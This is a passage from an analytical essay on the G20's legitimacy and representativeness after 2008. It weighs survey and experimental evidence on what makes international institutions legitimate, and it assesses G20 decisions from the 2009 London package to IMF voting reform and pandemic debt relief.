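A second proposal was a new economic council linked to the United Nations. International commissions had endorsed a top-level economic body in 1995 and 2001, and a UN commission led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz did so in 2009. Jesse Griffiths of the Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group that monitors the World Bank and IMF, supported Stiglitz's version. He thought only such a body could force through reform of the financial institutions, but considered it highly unlikely to happen.

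The most detailed plans relied on constituencies, groups of countries that share a seat and choose someone to speak for them. Most IMF members are already represented on its board this way. Støre suggested building regional constituencies around the existing G20 members. In *Global Economic Governance 2.0*, Vestergaard and Wade (2012) proposed replacing the G20 with a 25-seat Global Economic Council. Sixteen seats would be divided equally among Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas (including Australia and New Zealand), and the other nine would go to regions according to their output. At the time, this would have given Africa four seats and each of the other regions seven.

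Every country would belong to a constituency of at least three countries, which would elect the seat-holder with votes weighted by GDP. The United States or China could therefore hold a seat permanently but would have to consult at least two partners. Countries would renegotiate the constituencies about every five years so that the council adjusted as economies rose and fell, which the G20 has no mechanism for doing.

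Vestergaard and Wade's European example shows why large countries would resist. Every region except Africa could have two constituencies of three countries each, and the alliances with the largest combined economies would win them. Germany, France and the Netherlands might form one such alliance and take one of Europe's. If Italy, Russia and Turkey formed another, they would narrowly beat Britain, Spain and Poland to the second, and Britain would have to share a seat with at least four countries. Vestergaard and Wade conceded that the plan was "pie in the sky" for now, but they expected further financial crises to give it a chance.

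### Were universal bodies too slow?

Defenders reply that the world could not have waited for a more representative body in 2008. India's finance minister, Pranab Mukherjee, told GlobalCapital that the G20 was effective partly because it was small enough for "quick actions". Homi Kharas of the Brookings Institution thought that an inclusive body like the United Nations would be too unwieldy. The later record of large forums partly supports them. Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, observes that many governments want everyone included so that a few powerful states do not decide everything, but that the need for consensus among so many has produced delay and deadlock. His examples are the failed Doha trade round and the long negotiations over a pandemic treaty.

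The United Nations did not hold its own conference on the crisis until June 2009, seven months after the G20's Washington summit. The UN's size was only part of the reason it was slow. A forum usually looks ineffective when the main powers do not want it, and Wade writes that the G7 states were lukewarm about the conference and that the UN secretary-general's office was openly hostile to it in deference to them.

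The argument from speed is stronger against a meeting of 192 countries than against a council of 25. Wade counts 25 delegations from countries and regional groups at the G20's 2010 Seoul summit, including its many invited guests. A better defense of the G20 would be that nobody could have set up a new council in time. The World Bank's directors needed months of almost continuous negotiation to share out a shift of about 3 percentage points in votes, and dividing countries into 25 constituencies would surely have been harder. The IMF's board already existed, but it had no forum for leaders, as Vestergaard and Wade acknowledge.

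Speed is therefore a good defence of using the G20 in November 2008, but a much weaker one of the decision at Pittsburgh to make the group the permanent "premier forum". Støre accepted that the G20 had been useful when markets needed calming, but objected to what it became afterwards.

### Why more seats can satisfy one critic and alarm the other

The two arguments can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose G7 officials draft terms for restructuring poor countries' debts. If only the G7 endorses them, Zambia's government can dismiss them as the creditors' terms. If the African Union also endorses the same text, Zambia will find it harder to refuse. A critic of exclusion can count this as progress because a body Zambia belongs to took part, but a critic of co-optation will think Zambia is worse off because it faces the same terms with less standing to object.

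More seats may also help the countries that are already organised. The G7 governments still meet separately, and Wade writes that they saw the G20 from the start as a way to extend their influence through a larger body. Kahler found in 2013 that alliances among southern countries had not yet consistently increased their bargaining power. Each new member gains a veto, but a veto is not much use without the staff to follow the negotiations.

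The G20's treatment of guests shows how a group can widen while keeping an inner circle. At the Seoul summit, regional representatives, including Singapore for the small states' coalition, could each bring one person to the top table, while full members brought three. The 2019 review *A decade of G20 summitry* calls the general approach "differentiated inclusion", in which outsiders join some discussions but an inner circle can talk among itself first.

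Giving newcomers such as China and Brazil more control over the agenda would weaken the co-optation argument, but a Pacific island would still have no say. Vestergaard and Wade call this "multilateralism-of-the-big". Constituencies would give the island a representative, but if votes were weighted by GDP, a large partner in its constituency could always outvote it.

### What would count as evidence

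The arguments also lead to different expectations about what happens after a group widens:

| What to look at | If the co-optation argument is right | If the exclusion argument is right |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts initiatives and pays for them | Still mostly G7 governments | No clear expectation |
| Requests from new members that the G7 opposes | They win new wording but not money or changed rules | No clear expectation |
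| Conduct of new members | They endorse texts and seek national favours | They accept decisions more readily than before |
| Conduct of states still outside | No clear expectation | They contest decisions or turn to universal bodies |

The co-optation argument could be made to fit any outcome. Its supporters can treat a lack of gains for newcomers as evidence that the G7 kept control, and any gain as a concession to keep newcomers loyal. A gain should count against the argument only if G7 governments had resisted it and lost money or control because of it. Luckhurst, who thinks that developing countries did gain influence in the G20, needs cases of this kind too. A new development agenda that the G7 was happy to endorse would not show which view is right.

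Compliance by outsiders can also be misleading, since some of them are in no position to refuse. If outsiders adopted G20 decisions that they could have refused without serious consequences, that would be stronger evidence against the exclusion argument. The African Union's admission allows a more direct test, provided that African governments regard the AU's seat as theirs. If exclusion was the main obstacle, African governments should have become more willing to accept G20 decisions after 2023, while governments in the Caribbean and the Pacific should not have changed much. If the obstacle was G7 control, a seat alone should have made little difference to what African governments obtained.

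## Seats or results: what surveys say makes an institution legitimate

Supporters and critics of the G20 disagree about whether widening worked, but both assume that who takes part matters a lot. A third view is that people accept institutions that work well and treat countries fairly, whoever their members are. On this view, the G7 would have won about as much acceptance as the G20 did in 2009 if it had organised an equally good rescue.

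The idea is older than the G20. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) traces one version to the political scientists Leon Lindberg and Stuart Scheingold, who described a "permissive consensus" in which the public enjoys the benefits of international cooperation and takes little interest in how officials achieve it. Martin Edwards later found that people's opinions of the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization (WTO) depend mainly on how they think these bodies affect their own country's economy.

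The strict version of this view is that only results count. A looser version is that people also care whether an institution is open and even-handed, but not about how much say their own country has. On the strict version, admitting new members helps only if it leads to better decisions, while on the looser one it could also help by making the group look fairer.

### Elite confidence in the G20

*The Legitimacy of International Institutions among Rising and Established Powers* (Tallberg and Verhaegen, 2020) tests whether a country's say in an institution affects how legitimate its elites think the institution is. It uses interviews with 722 people in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States, from a survey that LegGov, a research programme at three Swedish universities, carried out between October 2017 and August 2019. About half were politicians, party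 officials, civil servants or diplomats, and the rest held leading posts in business, the media, research or civil society. Nobody has a complete list of a country's elite from which to draw a random sample, so the researchers picked important organisations and approached people in mid-level and senior positions there. The response rate was 38 per cent.

Interviewees rated their confidence in eight institutions, including the G20, on a four-point scale from "no confidence at all" to "a great deal". Surveys usually measure legitimacy by confidence, though confidence only roughly matches the definition. A Filipino diplomat might be confident that the G20 will act sensibly without believing that it has the right to decide for the Philippines.

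The study had two steps. The first compared each country's formal representation in an institution with the confidence of its elites. Only the Philippines, among the six countries, has no seat in the G20, so its elites should have had the least confidence if seats produce legitimacy. The table gives the percentage of interviewees who had "quite a lot" or "a great deal" of confidence in the G20:

| Country | G20 member | All elites | Political elites | Other elites |
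|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yes | 68 | 65 | 71 |
| Brazil | Yes | 60 | 61 | 59 |
| United States | Yes | 57 | 58 | 56 |
| Philippines | No | 43 | 48 | 37 |
| Germany | Yes | 39 | 50 | 29 |
| South Africa | Yes | 30 | 35 | 26 |

The Philippines, a non-member, came fourth in confidence in the G20, ahead of two members. Tallberg and Verhaegen had expected the G20 to be especially popular in Brazil, Russia and South Africa, because it gave them a role in running the world economy that the G7 did not. This held for Russia and Brazil, but South Africa had the lowest confidence. Tallberg and Verhaegen concluded that countries' representation in the G20 matched their confidence in it poorly, and that the same was true of the UN Security Council and the WTO.

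This is decent evidence against a large effect of seats, but I would not call it evidence of no effect.

The Philippines was the only non-member in the sample, and it had not campaigned against the G20's membership. With about 120 interviewees in each country, the four-point gap between the Philippines and Germany could easily be chance. Among political elites, who are closest to government decisions, four of the five members had more confidence than the Philippines, although Germany led by only two points. The poor match between membership and confidence therefore depends heavily on South Africa.

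South Africa's result fits the co-optation argument, since the country had been in the G20 for almost twenty years without much control over its agenda. But it is hard to blame the result on the G20's treatment of South Africa, because South African elites distrusted most of the institutions in the survey. They had the lowest confidence of the six countries in six of the eight, including the WTO, where South Africa formally has the same status as every other member.

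One way to allow for general distrust is to compare each country's confidence in the G20 with its average for the other seven institutions. On that measure, the G20 did worse in the Philippines (18 points below average) than in South Africa (16 below), Brazil (13 below), the United States (7 below) or Russia (12 above), and only Germany was lower (28 below). This fits better with the view that having a seat raises confidence. But if the comparison includes only the three institutions where all six countries have equal status, the Philippines again ranks above both Germany and South Africa. A large effect of membership would probably have shown up on both measures.

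Formal representation was most closely associated with confidence in the case of the International Criminal Court. Germany and Brazil both belong to the court, and 98 per cent of German elites and 81 per cent of Brazilian elites trusted it. But states choose whether to join, and elites who already trusted the court probably helped bring their countries in. The same problem affects any comparison of members with non-members where joining is voluntary.

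### Influence, fairness and effectiveness

In the second step, Tallberg and Verhaegen compared individuals' answers about the IMF, the Security Council and the UN climate convention, but not the G20. Interviewees estimated how much influence their own country had in each body and rated how democratic, effective and fair the body was. Tallberg and Verhaegen used a regression to estimate how each answer was related to confidence in the body, holding constant the other answers and the interviewee's education, household finances, global outlook, age and gender.

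People who thought their country had more influence in an institution were not reliably more confident in it, in the whole sample or in any of the six countries. Satisfaction with the institution itself predicted confidence much better. For the IMF, each extra point of satisfaction with its fairness roughly doubled the odds that someone had confidence in it, and this effect was significant in all six countries. An extra point of satisfaction with its effectiveness raised the odds by about a fifth. For the Security Council, effectiveness had the largest effect.

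These findings support the looser version of the third view better than the strict one, because fairness and democracy are partly about how an institution makes decisions. They are also consistent with representation mattering indirectly. Suppose a Brazilian official sees Brazil gain influence at the IMF, decides that the IMF has become fairer, and so trusts it more. A regression that compares her with a colleague who thinks the IMF equally fair will miss the effect of influence, because it worked through fairness. Tallberg and Verhaegen found only a weak correlation between perceived influence and the three ratings, which suggests that this was not happening on a large scale, though there could still be a modest effect.

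The estimates for influence are also imprecise. For the Security Council, each step up the four-point influence scale was associated with 48 per cent higher odds of confidence. If that estimate is right, moving from "no influence" to "a lot" would more than triple the odds. The true effect could be zero, but it could also be substantial.

Tallberg and Verhaegen seem to go too far when they infer that states which demand more voice in the name of legitimacy are mainly bargaining for concessions. A survey of how journalists, professors and officials in six countries form their opinions cannot show what the leaders who made such demands believed. Macky Sall, for example, could have wanted the influence of a G20 seat and also sincerely believed that Africa's exclusion was unjust.

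### News about developing countries' power

Experiments can separate causes better because researchers randomly assign who receives which information. In *Developing-Country Representation and Public Attitudes toward International Organizations*, McDowell, Steinberg and colleagues (2024) ran survey experiments in Argentina, China, South Africa and Turkey about an IMF reform that had moved some votes to developing countries. They found that greater representation of developing countries raised public support for taking part in the IMF by making its procedures seem fairer.

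*Descriptive Representation in International Organizations*, an earlier draft by McDowell, Steinberg and colleagues, gives effect sizes for three of the countries. All respondents read a short description of the IMF. One group also read that recent reforms had shifted decision-making power from rich countries toward developing ones. Another group read that rich countries held significantly more power, and a control group read nothing further. Everyone then answered a question that was being debated in their country in 2019. Argentines said whether their country should continue its IMF programme, Turks whether Turkey should seek IMF help, and Chinese respondents whether China should support the IMF's role in the world economy.

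| Country | Respondents | Scale | Reform news compared with reminder of rich countries' power | Reform news compared with no news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1,693 | 5 points | +0.16 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Turkey | 1,626 | 5 points | +0.17 | +0.11 (marginally significant) |
| China | 1,568 | 11 points | +0.36 | +0.28 |

These figures adjust for age, education and similar characteristics. Without the adjustment, the first Argentine figure falls to 0.10 and is no longer statistically significant. The Turkish sample was nationally representative and the Argentine one represented the urban population, but the Chinese respondents came from an online crowd-working site.

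The effects in the first comparison are all about 4 per cent of the scale's range. This is small, though a fair amount for a single sentence. An effect of this size would not have changed the political situation in Turkey, where more than half of the control group strongly disagreed with asking the IMF for help.

McDowell and colleagues also asked whether respondents trusted the IMF to make decisions fairly and whether they expected it to offer good terms. Greater perceived fairness accounted for more than half of the gain in support in Argentina and Turkey, and nearly all of it in China. Expectations of better terms made a statistically clear contribution only in China, which was not a likely borrower. To check that respondents were not just reacting to the word "reforms", the researchers told another Chinese sample in 2020 that the IMF had harmonised its administrative processes. This message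 had no effect, while the news about developing countries raised support again.

This conflicts with the elite survey less than it first appears to. Both studies found that perceived fairness matters for the IMF, and the experiments also found that people judge fairness partly by who holds power. But the result should worry critics of co-optation. The news raised support even though it didn't specify how much power had moved, so a token reform might have raised support just as much.

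### Equal say compared with other qualities

News about representation might still matter less than other good news. Dellmuth and colleagues tested this in late 2016 with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Each respondent outside the control group read a favourable statement about the UN or the IMF, such as that the IMF responds on time to financial crises, and then rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The statements covered six qualities, three of procedure and three of performance. Averaged over the institutions, they raised confidence by these amounts:

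- promoting democracy within countries: 0.53
- making decisions efficiently: 0.46
- making decisions openly: 0.43
- distributing benefits equally: 0.38
- solving problems effectively: 0.37
- giving countries an equal say: 0.26

Equal say had the smallest effect of the six and was the only one without a significant effect for the IMF. The strict version of the third view is also poorly supported, since efficient and open procedures raised confidence at least as much as solving problems did.

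The weak result for equal say may partly reflect which countries were surveyed. Two of the four, Germany and the United States, have far more votes in the IMF than most members. An equal say for every country would reduce their power, so their citizens had less reason to welcome it than Filipinos or South Africans did. McDowell and colleagues surveyed only countries with less voting power.

The type of institution also mattered. Five of the six statements raised confidence in the IMF, two raised confidence in the UN's work on military conflict, and none raised confidence in its work on climate change. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that people expect more of institutions with more authority over them. The G20's decisions are not binding, so news about its membership might move opinion less than similar news about the IMF. But people also seem to respond more to news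 about institutions they know little about, which could make the effect larger for the G20.

### A seat for one's own country

The experiments described so far concerned developing countries in general or all countries equally. In *Good Governance and the Legitimacy of International Organizations*, Custer, Heinzel and colleagues tested the effect of a seat for the respondent's own country. From February to June 2024, they surveyed about 2,000 officials, civil-society leaders, academics and others who work on development policy in 148 low- and middle-income countries and territories. Tanzania supplied the most respondents and Uganda the third most, so African opinion is much better represented than in the LegGov survey. Only about 4 per cent of those who received the invitation answered these questions, though the researchers weighted the answers to reduce the resulting bias.

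Each respondent rated two imaginary aid organisations whose features varied at random. A seat on the governing body with fewer votes than powerful members raised confidence in the organisation's decision-making by 0.13 on a five-point scale, compared with no seat. A seat with equal votes raised it by about twice as much. Consulting affected people or civil society raised confidence more, by 0.39, as did a duty to investigate complaints (0.36) and publishing information about projects (0.34).

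Government officials cared more about seats than civil-society leaders did, for whom the effect was not significant. This matters for the G20 because governments decide whether to endorse and carry out its decisions. The results suggest that the terms of a seat matter as well as having one. The African Union's seat resembles the one with equal votes, but Tanzania, for example, shares it with 54 other countries, and none of these studies tested a shared seat.

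Custer and colleagues then asked the same respondents to rate real organisations they had dealt with. Bodies that gave some countries more votes than others scored no worse than the rest. Only the involvement of outside groups was associated with higher ratings. The researchers had no consistent data on which countries held seats in each body, so they could not test again whether people rate a body higher when their own country has a seat. They suggest that organisations with poor reputations may have reformed the most, that respondents may not know about the reforms, or that any gain in confidence may fade.

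### Black leaders and the question of tokenism

Representation can also affect confidence even when a country gains no votes. In *Race, Representation, and the Legitimacy of International Organizations*, Steinberg and McDowell (2024) ran ten experiments in South Africa, the United States and Kenya on the effect of having a Black leader. This has some bearing on the G20, because activists have called its near-complete exclusion of Black-majority countries "institutional racism".

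Separating race from region was difficult because nearly all Black leaders of international organisations have been African. But the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, is a citizen of both Nigeria and the United States, so Steinberg and McDowell could truthfully describe her as "American", "a Black American" or "a Black African". Calling her a Black American rather than just American raised confidence in the WTO by about 0.6 points on an eleven-point scale among Black South Africans and 0.7 among Black Americans. The effect was smaller among white respondents in both countries.

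Black South Africans had about the same confidence in the WTO whether they read that its leader was a Black American or a Black African, so shared race mattered more to them than shared region. Africans may therefore not feel represented by a body just because it has "African" in its name, although the African Union's seat for 55 states is quite different from one leader's background.

Nine of the ten experiments found a significant positive effect among Black respondents, and the tenth came close. The effects were smaller in Kenya, where ethnicity is a more important political identity than race. Steinberg and McDowell warn that people may come to see such appointments as tokenism if they do not improve the lives of marginalised groups. They also note that having a Black president did not protect the International Criminal Court from accusations of racial bias in its prosecutions. The experiments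 measured immediate reactions to an appointment, so they do not show how long the goodwill lasts.

### How the findings can all hold

Part of the explanation is that the studies asked different people. Elites usually know more about the IMF than the public does, so one sentence about voting power is less likely to change their minds. Tallberg, Verhaegen and other colleagues separately found a notable gap between elites' and citizens' confidence for all six organisations they examined and in four of five countries. But the book *Legitimacy Politics* reviews evidence that citizens adjust their opinions when elites publicly praise or criticise international organisations. African presidents who welcomed the AU's seat might therefore have improved the G20's reputation at home, even among people who knew little about it.

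Custer and colleagues' experiment shows, however, that elites do care about representation. The studies also examined different kinds of voice. Tallberg and Verhaegen measured how much influence people thought their own country had, while McDowell and colleagues told people that countries like theirs had gained power. An Argentine could welcome that news even though Argentina's own share of IMF votes fell slightly in the reform.

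The largest difference is probably between experiments and comparisons of real institutions. An experiment draws attention to one feature and holds everything else constant. When people rate a real institution, they also think of its past loans, its scandals and what they have heard from politicians, and many do not know who sits on its board. Custer and colleagues found that the same respondents cared about votes in imaginary organisations but did not give lower ratings to real ones with unequal voting. A seat can therefore have a real effect that is too small to stand out among these other influences.

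The evidence favours the looser version of the third view. People care about fairness, openness and competence, and they treat representation as one sign of fairness. Admitting more members can probably raise confidence a little among people who notice, but it is unlikely to make up for poor results or closed procedures. It is uncertain how far this applies to the G20, because only the LegGov survey asked about the G20, and it ended four years before the AU joined.

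### From opinion to what governments do

None of these surveys measured whether governments endorsed, carried out or ignored a decision. *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?* (Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk, 2024) comes closest. It surveyed 978 officials of 35 international organisations, who read about an imaginary organisation and estimated how far its member states would comply with its rules. They expected more compliance if all members could take part in decisions than if a few powerful states dominated. The difference was about 0.15 on a scale from −2 to 2, slightly less than the 0.17 difference between an organisation that could impose economic sanctions and one that could only name and shame.

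The officials have seen how states behave, so their estimates are some evidence. But they may also want to believe that fair procedures work. The four features in the experiment together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in their answers. The question was also about how an organisation treats existing members, not about admitting new ones.

*On Legitimacy Crises and the Resources of Global Governance Institutions* (Bes, Sommerer and Agné, 2019) tracked the staff and money of 21 institutions from 1985 to 2015. It found that criticism by elites led to deep cuts in the short and medium term, while mass protests took longer to have an effect. Elite opinion is therefore likely to be a better guide than public opinion to what governments will do soon. The G20 has no staff or budget to cut, so governments that lose confidence in it have to show this in other ways. *Global Legitimacy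 Crises* (Sommerer, Agné and colleagues) compared crises in 32 organisations over three decades and argued that a crisis can also have positive effects.

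## What changed in the G20's decisions after 2008

The G20's main decisions can show whether new members changed what the group does, which surveys cannot. We can only guess whether the G7 would have done the same alone, but some guesses are better supported than others. The other members probably made little difference to measures that G7 governments had already started on and could pay for themselves. They probably mattered when a measure needed money or consent that only they could give.

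### The London package

In the G20's *Global Plan for Recovery and Reform* (2009), the leaders who met in London on 2 April 2009 announced $1.1 trillion of support for the world economy. It had four main parts:

- $500 billion more for the IMF to lend, which would treble its resources to $750 billion
- $250 billion of new Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that the IMF creates and shares out among its members according to their quotas
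- at least $250 billion over two years for trade finance, the short-term credit that exporters and importers rely on
- at least $100 billion of extra lending by the World Bank and the regional development banks

The leaders described $850 billion of this as support for emerging and developing countries. That is the whole package except the trade finance, so it seems to include all the new SDRs. But the G20's *Declaration on Delivering Resources through the International Financial Institutions* (2009), issued the same day, put developing countries' share of the SDRs at $100 billion. The leaders also promised the poorest countries $6 billion in cheap IMF finance over two to three years, paid for partly by selling gold.

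In *The Status Quo Crisis*, the political economist Eric Helleiner doubts that the package did much to end the crisis. He points out that the IMF already had $250 billion before the London summit. From September 2008 to August 2009 it committed just under $167 billion to countries that were in difficulty or wanted a precautionary credit line, and they drew only about $43 billion. The IMF could therefore have met every request without the money from the summit. The SDRs arrived in August, a month before the leaders declared in Pittsburgh that their plan had worked. Critics also complained that most of the trade finance was export aid that governments were already giving.

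Demand was low partly because many governments still resented the conditions the IMF attached to its loans during the Asian crisis of 1997–98. South Korea's currency fell sharply in late 2008, but its finance minister, Kang Man-soo, said he would never apply for an IMF loan because of how Koreans felt about the Fund. Although South Korea had a seat at the summit that tripled the IMF's resources, it still did not want to borrow from the IMF.

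The increase in the IMF's funds could calm markets even if no country borrowed the money, and G20 officials had called it a precaution. The larger fund was probably more useful later, when the IMF lent over $100 billion to Greece, Ireland and Portugal. But the G7 could have raised most of the money alone, since, as Wade noted, it came mostly from G7 states as credit lines. Brazil, China and Russia bought IMF bonds instead, which let them avoid a longer commitment while they waited for more votes at the IMF.

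### The pledge against trade barriers

At their first summit, in Washington, the leaders had promised not to raise new barriers to trade or investment for twelve months. In London they extended the promise to the end of 2010 and said they would promptly undo any measure that broke it. According to Helleiner, seventeen members broke the promise within six months of the Washington summit.

In September 2009, Global Trade Alert, a team of trade analysts who track government measures, published *Broken promises*. The report counted at least 121 harmful measures by G20 governments, or about one every three days (quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Protectionism*). One came just before the Pittsburgh summit, when the United States announced a 35 per cent tariff on Chinese tyres (ABC News, *G-20 vows against protectionism not always kept*).

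A count like this gives a tariff on tyres the same weight as a tariff on all imports. In *The System Worked* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Drezner looks instead at how much trade the measures affected. He reports that protectionist measures in the first year after the peak of the crisis affected less than 0.8 per cent of world trade, and those of 2010 only 0.2 per cent. Most members broke the pledge but did little damage to trade.

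The pledge was probably not what restrained them. A comparison published on the economics website VoxEU before the 2013 St Petersburg summit found that G20 members had raised trade barriers more often than the ten next-largest trading nations, which had made no such pledge. The pledge may still have had some effect, because bigger economies have more industries asking for protection and might have raised even more barriers without it.

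WTO rules are a better explanation, because governments that break them can face a legal dispute and retaliation. Many companies also had less reason to want tariffs because they depended on imported parts. Even the monitoring began before the G20 leaders asked for a report. The WTO's head had set up a task force in October 2008 to track new trade measures, and it had already issued its first report by then.

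Russia was the only G20 country that had not yet joined the WTO, so the pledge could have made the most difference there. But Drezner writes that temporary barriers were concentrated in Russia and Argentina.

G20 members have since shown much less restraint in restricting trade. The share of G20 imports under trade restrictions rose from 12.9 to 22.0 per cent between two successive WTO reports, according to World Trade Scanner's *Four-Fold Surge in New Tariffs Found in WTO Report on G20*, which covers a 2025 WTO report.

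### Did the G20 stop the crisis?

Drezner argues that "the system worked", by which he means all the rules and institutions that govern the world economy, including the G20, the IMF, the WTO and cooperation among central banks. He compares the recovery with what happened after 1929. Industrial output fell more steeply in the first year of the 2008 crisis, and trade fell more than twice as much. But four years after the crisis began, world industrial output was 10 per cent above its earlier level and trade was 5 per cent above. At the same point in the 1930s, output was still a third below its earlier level and trade was 25 per cent below.

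He credits this partly to governments, which kept markets open and spent heavily to support demand. The London plan put the total fiscal expansion at $5 trillion by the end of 2010. Even Germany, whose finance minister had attacked "crass Keynesianism" in December 2008, enacted the world's third-largest stimulus in 2009. Drezner attributes the reversal to pressure from economists and other G20 members.

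Helleiner accepts that the stimulus helped but doubts that the G20 caused it. China announced its programme of 4 trillion yuan, about $586 billion, five days before the Washington summit. Central banks had been cutting interest rates since 2007. Detailed studies of the German stimulus attribute it to elections, interest groups and domestic ideas, and don't mention the G20.

The G20 could still have helped by reassuring governments that others would spend too. When one country spends alone, part of the money goes on imports and supports jobs elsewhere, so each government has more reason to act if its neighbours do. British officials hoped for this effect. But leaders at the Washington summit endorsed stimulus only "as appropriate", and such a loose promise probably changed few budgets. Governments had already announced most of the big programmes by the time of the firmer London statement.

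Helleiner argues that the most important cooperation was lending by the US Federal Reserve, which the G20 did not help organise. Many European banks had bought American assets with short-term dollar loans. When lenders stopped renewing those loans, the banks needed dollars, which the European Central Bank (ECB) could not print. The Federal Reserve supplied them through currency swaps, in which the ECB exchanged euros for dollars and lent the dollars to its banks. The ECB later returned the dollars with interest and got its euros back at the original exchange rate.

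The Federal Reserve opened its first swap lines in December 2007. By mid-October 2008 it had removed all limits on the lines for the central banks of the eurozone, Britain, Japan and Switzerland, and later that month it offered $30 billion each to Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea. Foreign central banks' borrowing through the lines peaked at almost $600 billion at the end of 2008, far more than the IMF lent at any point in the crisis. All the lines were in place before the G20 leaders first met.

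Helleiner said in a 2015 Good Authority interview, *The G20 didn't help much during the financial crisis*, that a collapse like the Great Depression would have been much more likely without American lending. In *Legacies of 2008* (2021), he again put the swaps first among examples of cooperation during the crisis and said they were often neglected.

Drezner and Helleiner disagree less than their titles suggest. Drezner also counts the swaps as a success, because central banks are part of what he calls the system, and he concedes that G20 statements may only have described what governments already wanted to do. They mainly disagree about how much the G20 added. Helleiner has the better evidence on that question, because most of the important measures came before the G20 acted.

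The G20 may have indirectly affected which countries received dollar swap lines from the Federal Reserve. *Why Did the US Federal Reserve Unprecedentedly Offer Swap Lines*, a political economy paper, argues that the four emerging economies got them because Washington needed closer ties with such countries as the G20 became more important. The timing fits, since President Bush had announced the first summit only days earlier. But one of the four, Singapore, was not a G20 member, and China, India, Indonesia and South Africa, which were members, got no swap line. Other researchers point out that the Federal Reserve chose countries where large American banks had lent the most, which seems at least as good an explanation.

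The swap lines expired in February 2010. The G20 then considered a permanent network of swaps, which would have given more countries a source of dollars without IMF conditions. Only the Federal Reserve could create dollars, and the G20's members could not outvote or replace it. American officials worried about the burden on the Federal Reserve, and the G20 dropped the idea.

### Seats on the bodies that write bank rules

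Drezner anticipates the objection that cooperation was easy because everyone wanted the same thing. He replies that governments also changed who held influence in international bodies. Such changes are better evidence of real cooperation because they are difficult, since someone has to lose influence.

The Basel Committee grew from 13 members to 27 in 2009 by taking in the G20's developing countries and a few others. At the London summit, the leaders also replaced the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 had created ten years earlier, with the Financial Stability Board. Every G20 country joined the new board, and Brazil, China, India and Russia each got three seats, as many as a G7 country.

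The Basel Committee's first big task after it added members was Basel III, a set of stricter rules that roughly tripled the high-quality capital banks must hold against losses. The committee negotiated it in two years, while the previous version took more than six years with half as many members. The widening does not seem to have slowed the work, but the crisis had also made regulators unusually willing to agree.

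There is much less sign that the new members influenced the rules. Helleiner found that officials from China and other emerging economies kept a low profile in the debates. The United States had the most influence, partly because it reformed its own rules early and other countries used them as a starting point. Chinese officials avoided risks and prioritized their existing domestic economic strategy. This matches Kahler's description of rising powers as moderate reformers.

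Capital controls, which limit the flow of money across borders, are the one possible exception. The IMF had long discouraged them, but by November 2012 it had officially accepted that they could be useful in some circumstances. Drezner treats this as a shift towards developing countries' concerns. Helleiner is less impressed, because the new statements were cautious and the IMF's founding treaty had always given countries the right to use controls. Although the change probably made controls easier for finance ministers to defend, it gave countries no new powers.

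The seats are also weaker evidence of G7 generosity than Drezner's test requires, and a critic could reasonably call them co-optation. In his Good Authority interview, Helleiner said that Chinese leaders appreciated American support for giving China a greater voice in these bodies. Washington thus gained goodwill while giving up little, since the Financial Stability Board has no formal power over its members and relies on peer review and publicity.

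Even a quiet member gets some protection. In 2010 the Board announced that it might penalise countries that ignored basic standards on sharing information with foreign regulators. It could do so only if all its members agreed, so any member could veto action against itself, but non-members could not.

### The IMF voting reform

IMF voting shares are a harder test, because one country's share can grow only if another's shrinks. At the Seoul summit in November 2010, the G20 agreed to move 6 per cent of voting shares to under-represented emerging economies (Bradford and Coulibaly, 2025, *Strengthening cooperation for a changing world*). China would become the third-largest shareholder, and Brazil, India and Russia would also be in the top ten.

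The reform needed the consent of members with 85 per cent of the votes. The United States had more than 16 per cent, enough to block it. Congress did not approve the reform until December 2015, so it took effect only in January 2016. The United States kept enough votes to block any similar decision in future.

IMF members had already agreed to a smaller reform in April 2008, before the G20 leaders first met, so some further shift was likely. But the emerging economies pressed for it at every early summit and probably got a larger one as a result.

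### Suspending poor countries' debt payments

The newcomers mattered most on debt, because some of them were large lenders. In April 2020, as the pandemic cut poor countries' incomes, the G20's finance ministers offered to let 73 of these countries suspend repayments on loans from other governments. The heads of the IMF and the World Bank had called for this in March, and African finance ministers had also asked for relief.

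The G7's finance ministers had said a day earlier that they were ready to suspend debt payments if the other government lenders in the G20 joined them. The condition made sense because if Zambia stopped paying France but kept paying China, some of the money France had temporarily given up might go to China. The G7 could suspend only the payments owed to its own members, and China was the largest government lender to many of these countries.

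The G20's Debt Service Suspension Initiative ran from May 2020 to December 2021. According to the World Bank, 48 countries took part and postponed about $12.9 billion in debt payments. The G20 asked private lenders to join voluntarily, but almost none did. Some eligible governments stayed out because they feared that asking for help would damage their credit ratings.

Mahapatra and Ghosh, in *G20*, credit the suspension with "billions of dollars in relief". It did free up billions in cash for governments during the pandemic, but the G20 designed it to keep the present value of their debt unchanged. Present value is what future payments are worth today, given the interest that money could earn before the payments are due.

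Suppose a government owes $100 million today. Its lender agrees to wait and charges 3 per cent a year on whatever is outstanding. The government pays only interest in the first year and then repays the loan in three equal parts:

| Years from now | Payment ($ million) | Present value at 3 per cent ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 36.3 | 34.2 |
| 3 | 35.3 | 32.3 |
| 4 | 34.3 | 30.5 |
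| Total | 109.0 | 100.0 |

*Figures are rounded, so the columns may not add up exactly.*

The government has $100 million more to spend this year and pays $109 million later. The lender has lost nothing in present value. If it had charged no interest, the government's full repayment of $100 million would have had a present value of about $91.5 million.

A deferral can still help a government that can borrow only at high interest rates. If its only alternative was a loan at 10 per cent, the payments in the table would have a present value of about $83 million, a saving of $17 million. But a deferral is not enough for a government that already owes more than it can ever repay, because the suspended payments come due on top of its other debts.

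### The Common Framework

For those cases the G20 agreed the Common Framework in November 2020. A government first asks for help and negotiates an IMF programme, which sets how much its debt has to fall. Its government lenders then form a committee and agree terms together. Finally, the borrower has to seek terms at least as generous from its private lenders. The lenders said they would write off debt only in the most difficult cases. They preferred to lower interest rates and allow more time to repay, which can reduce the debt's present value, as the example shows.

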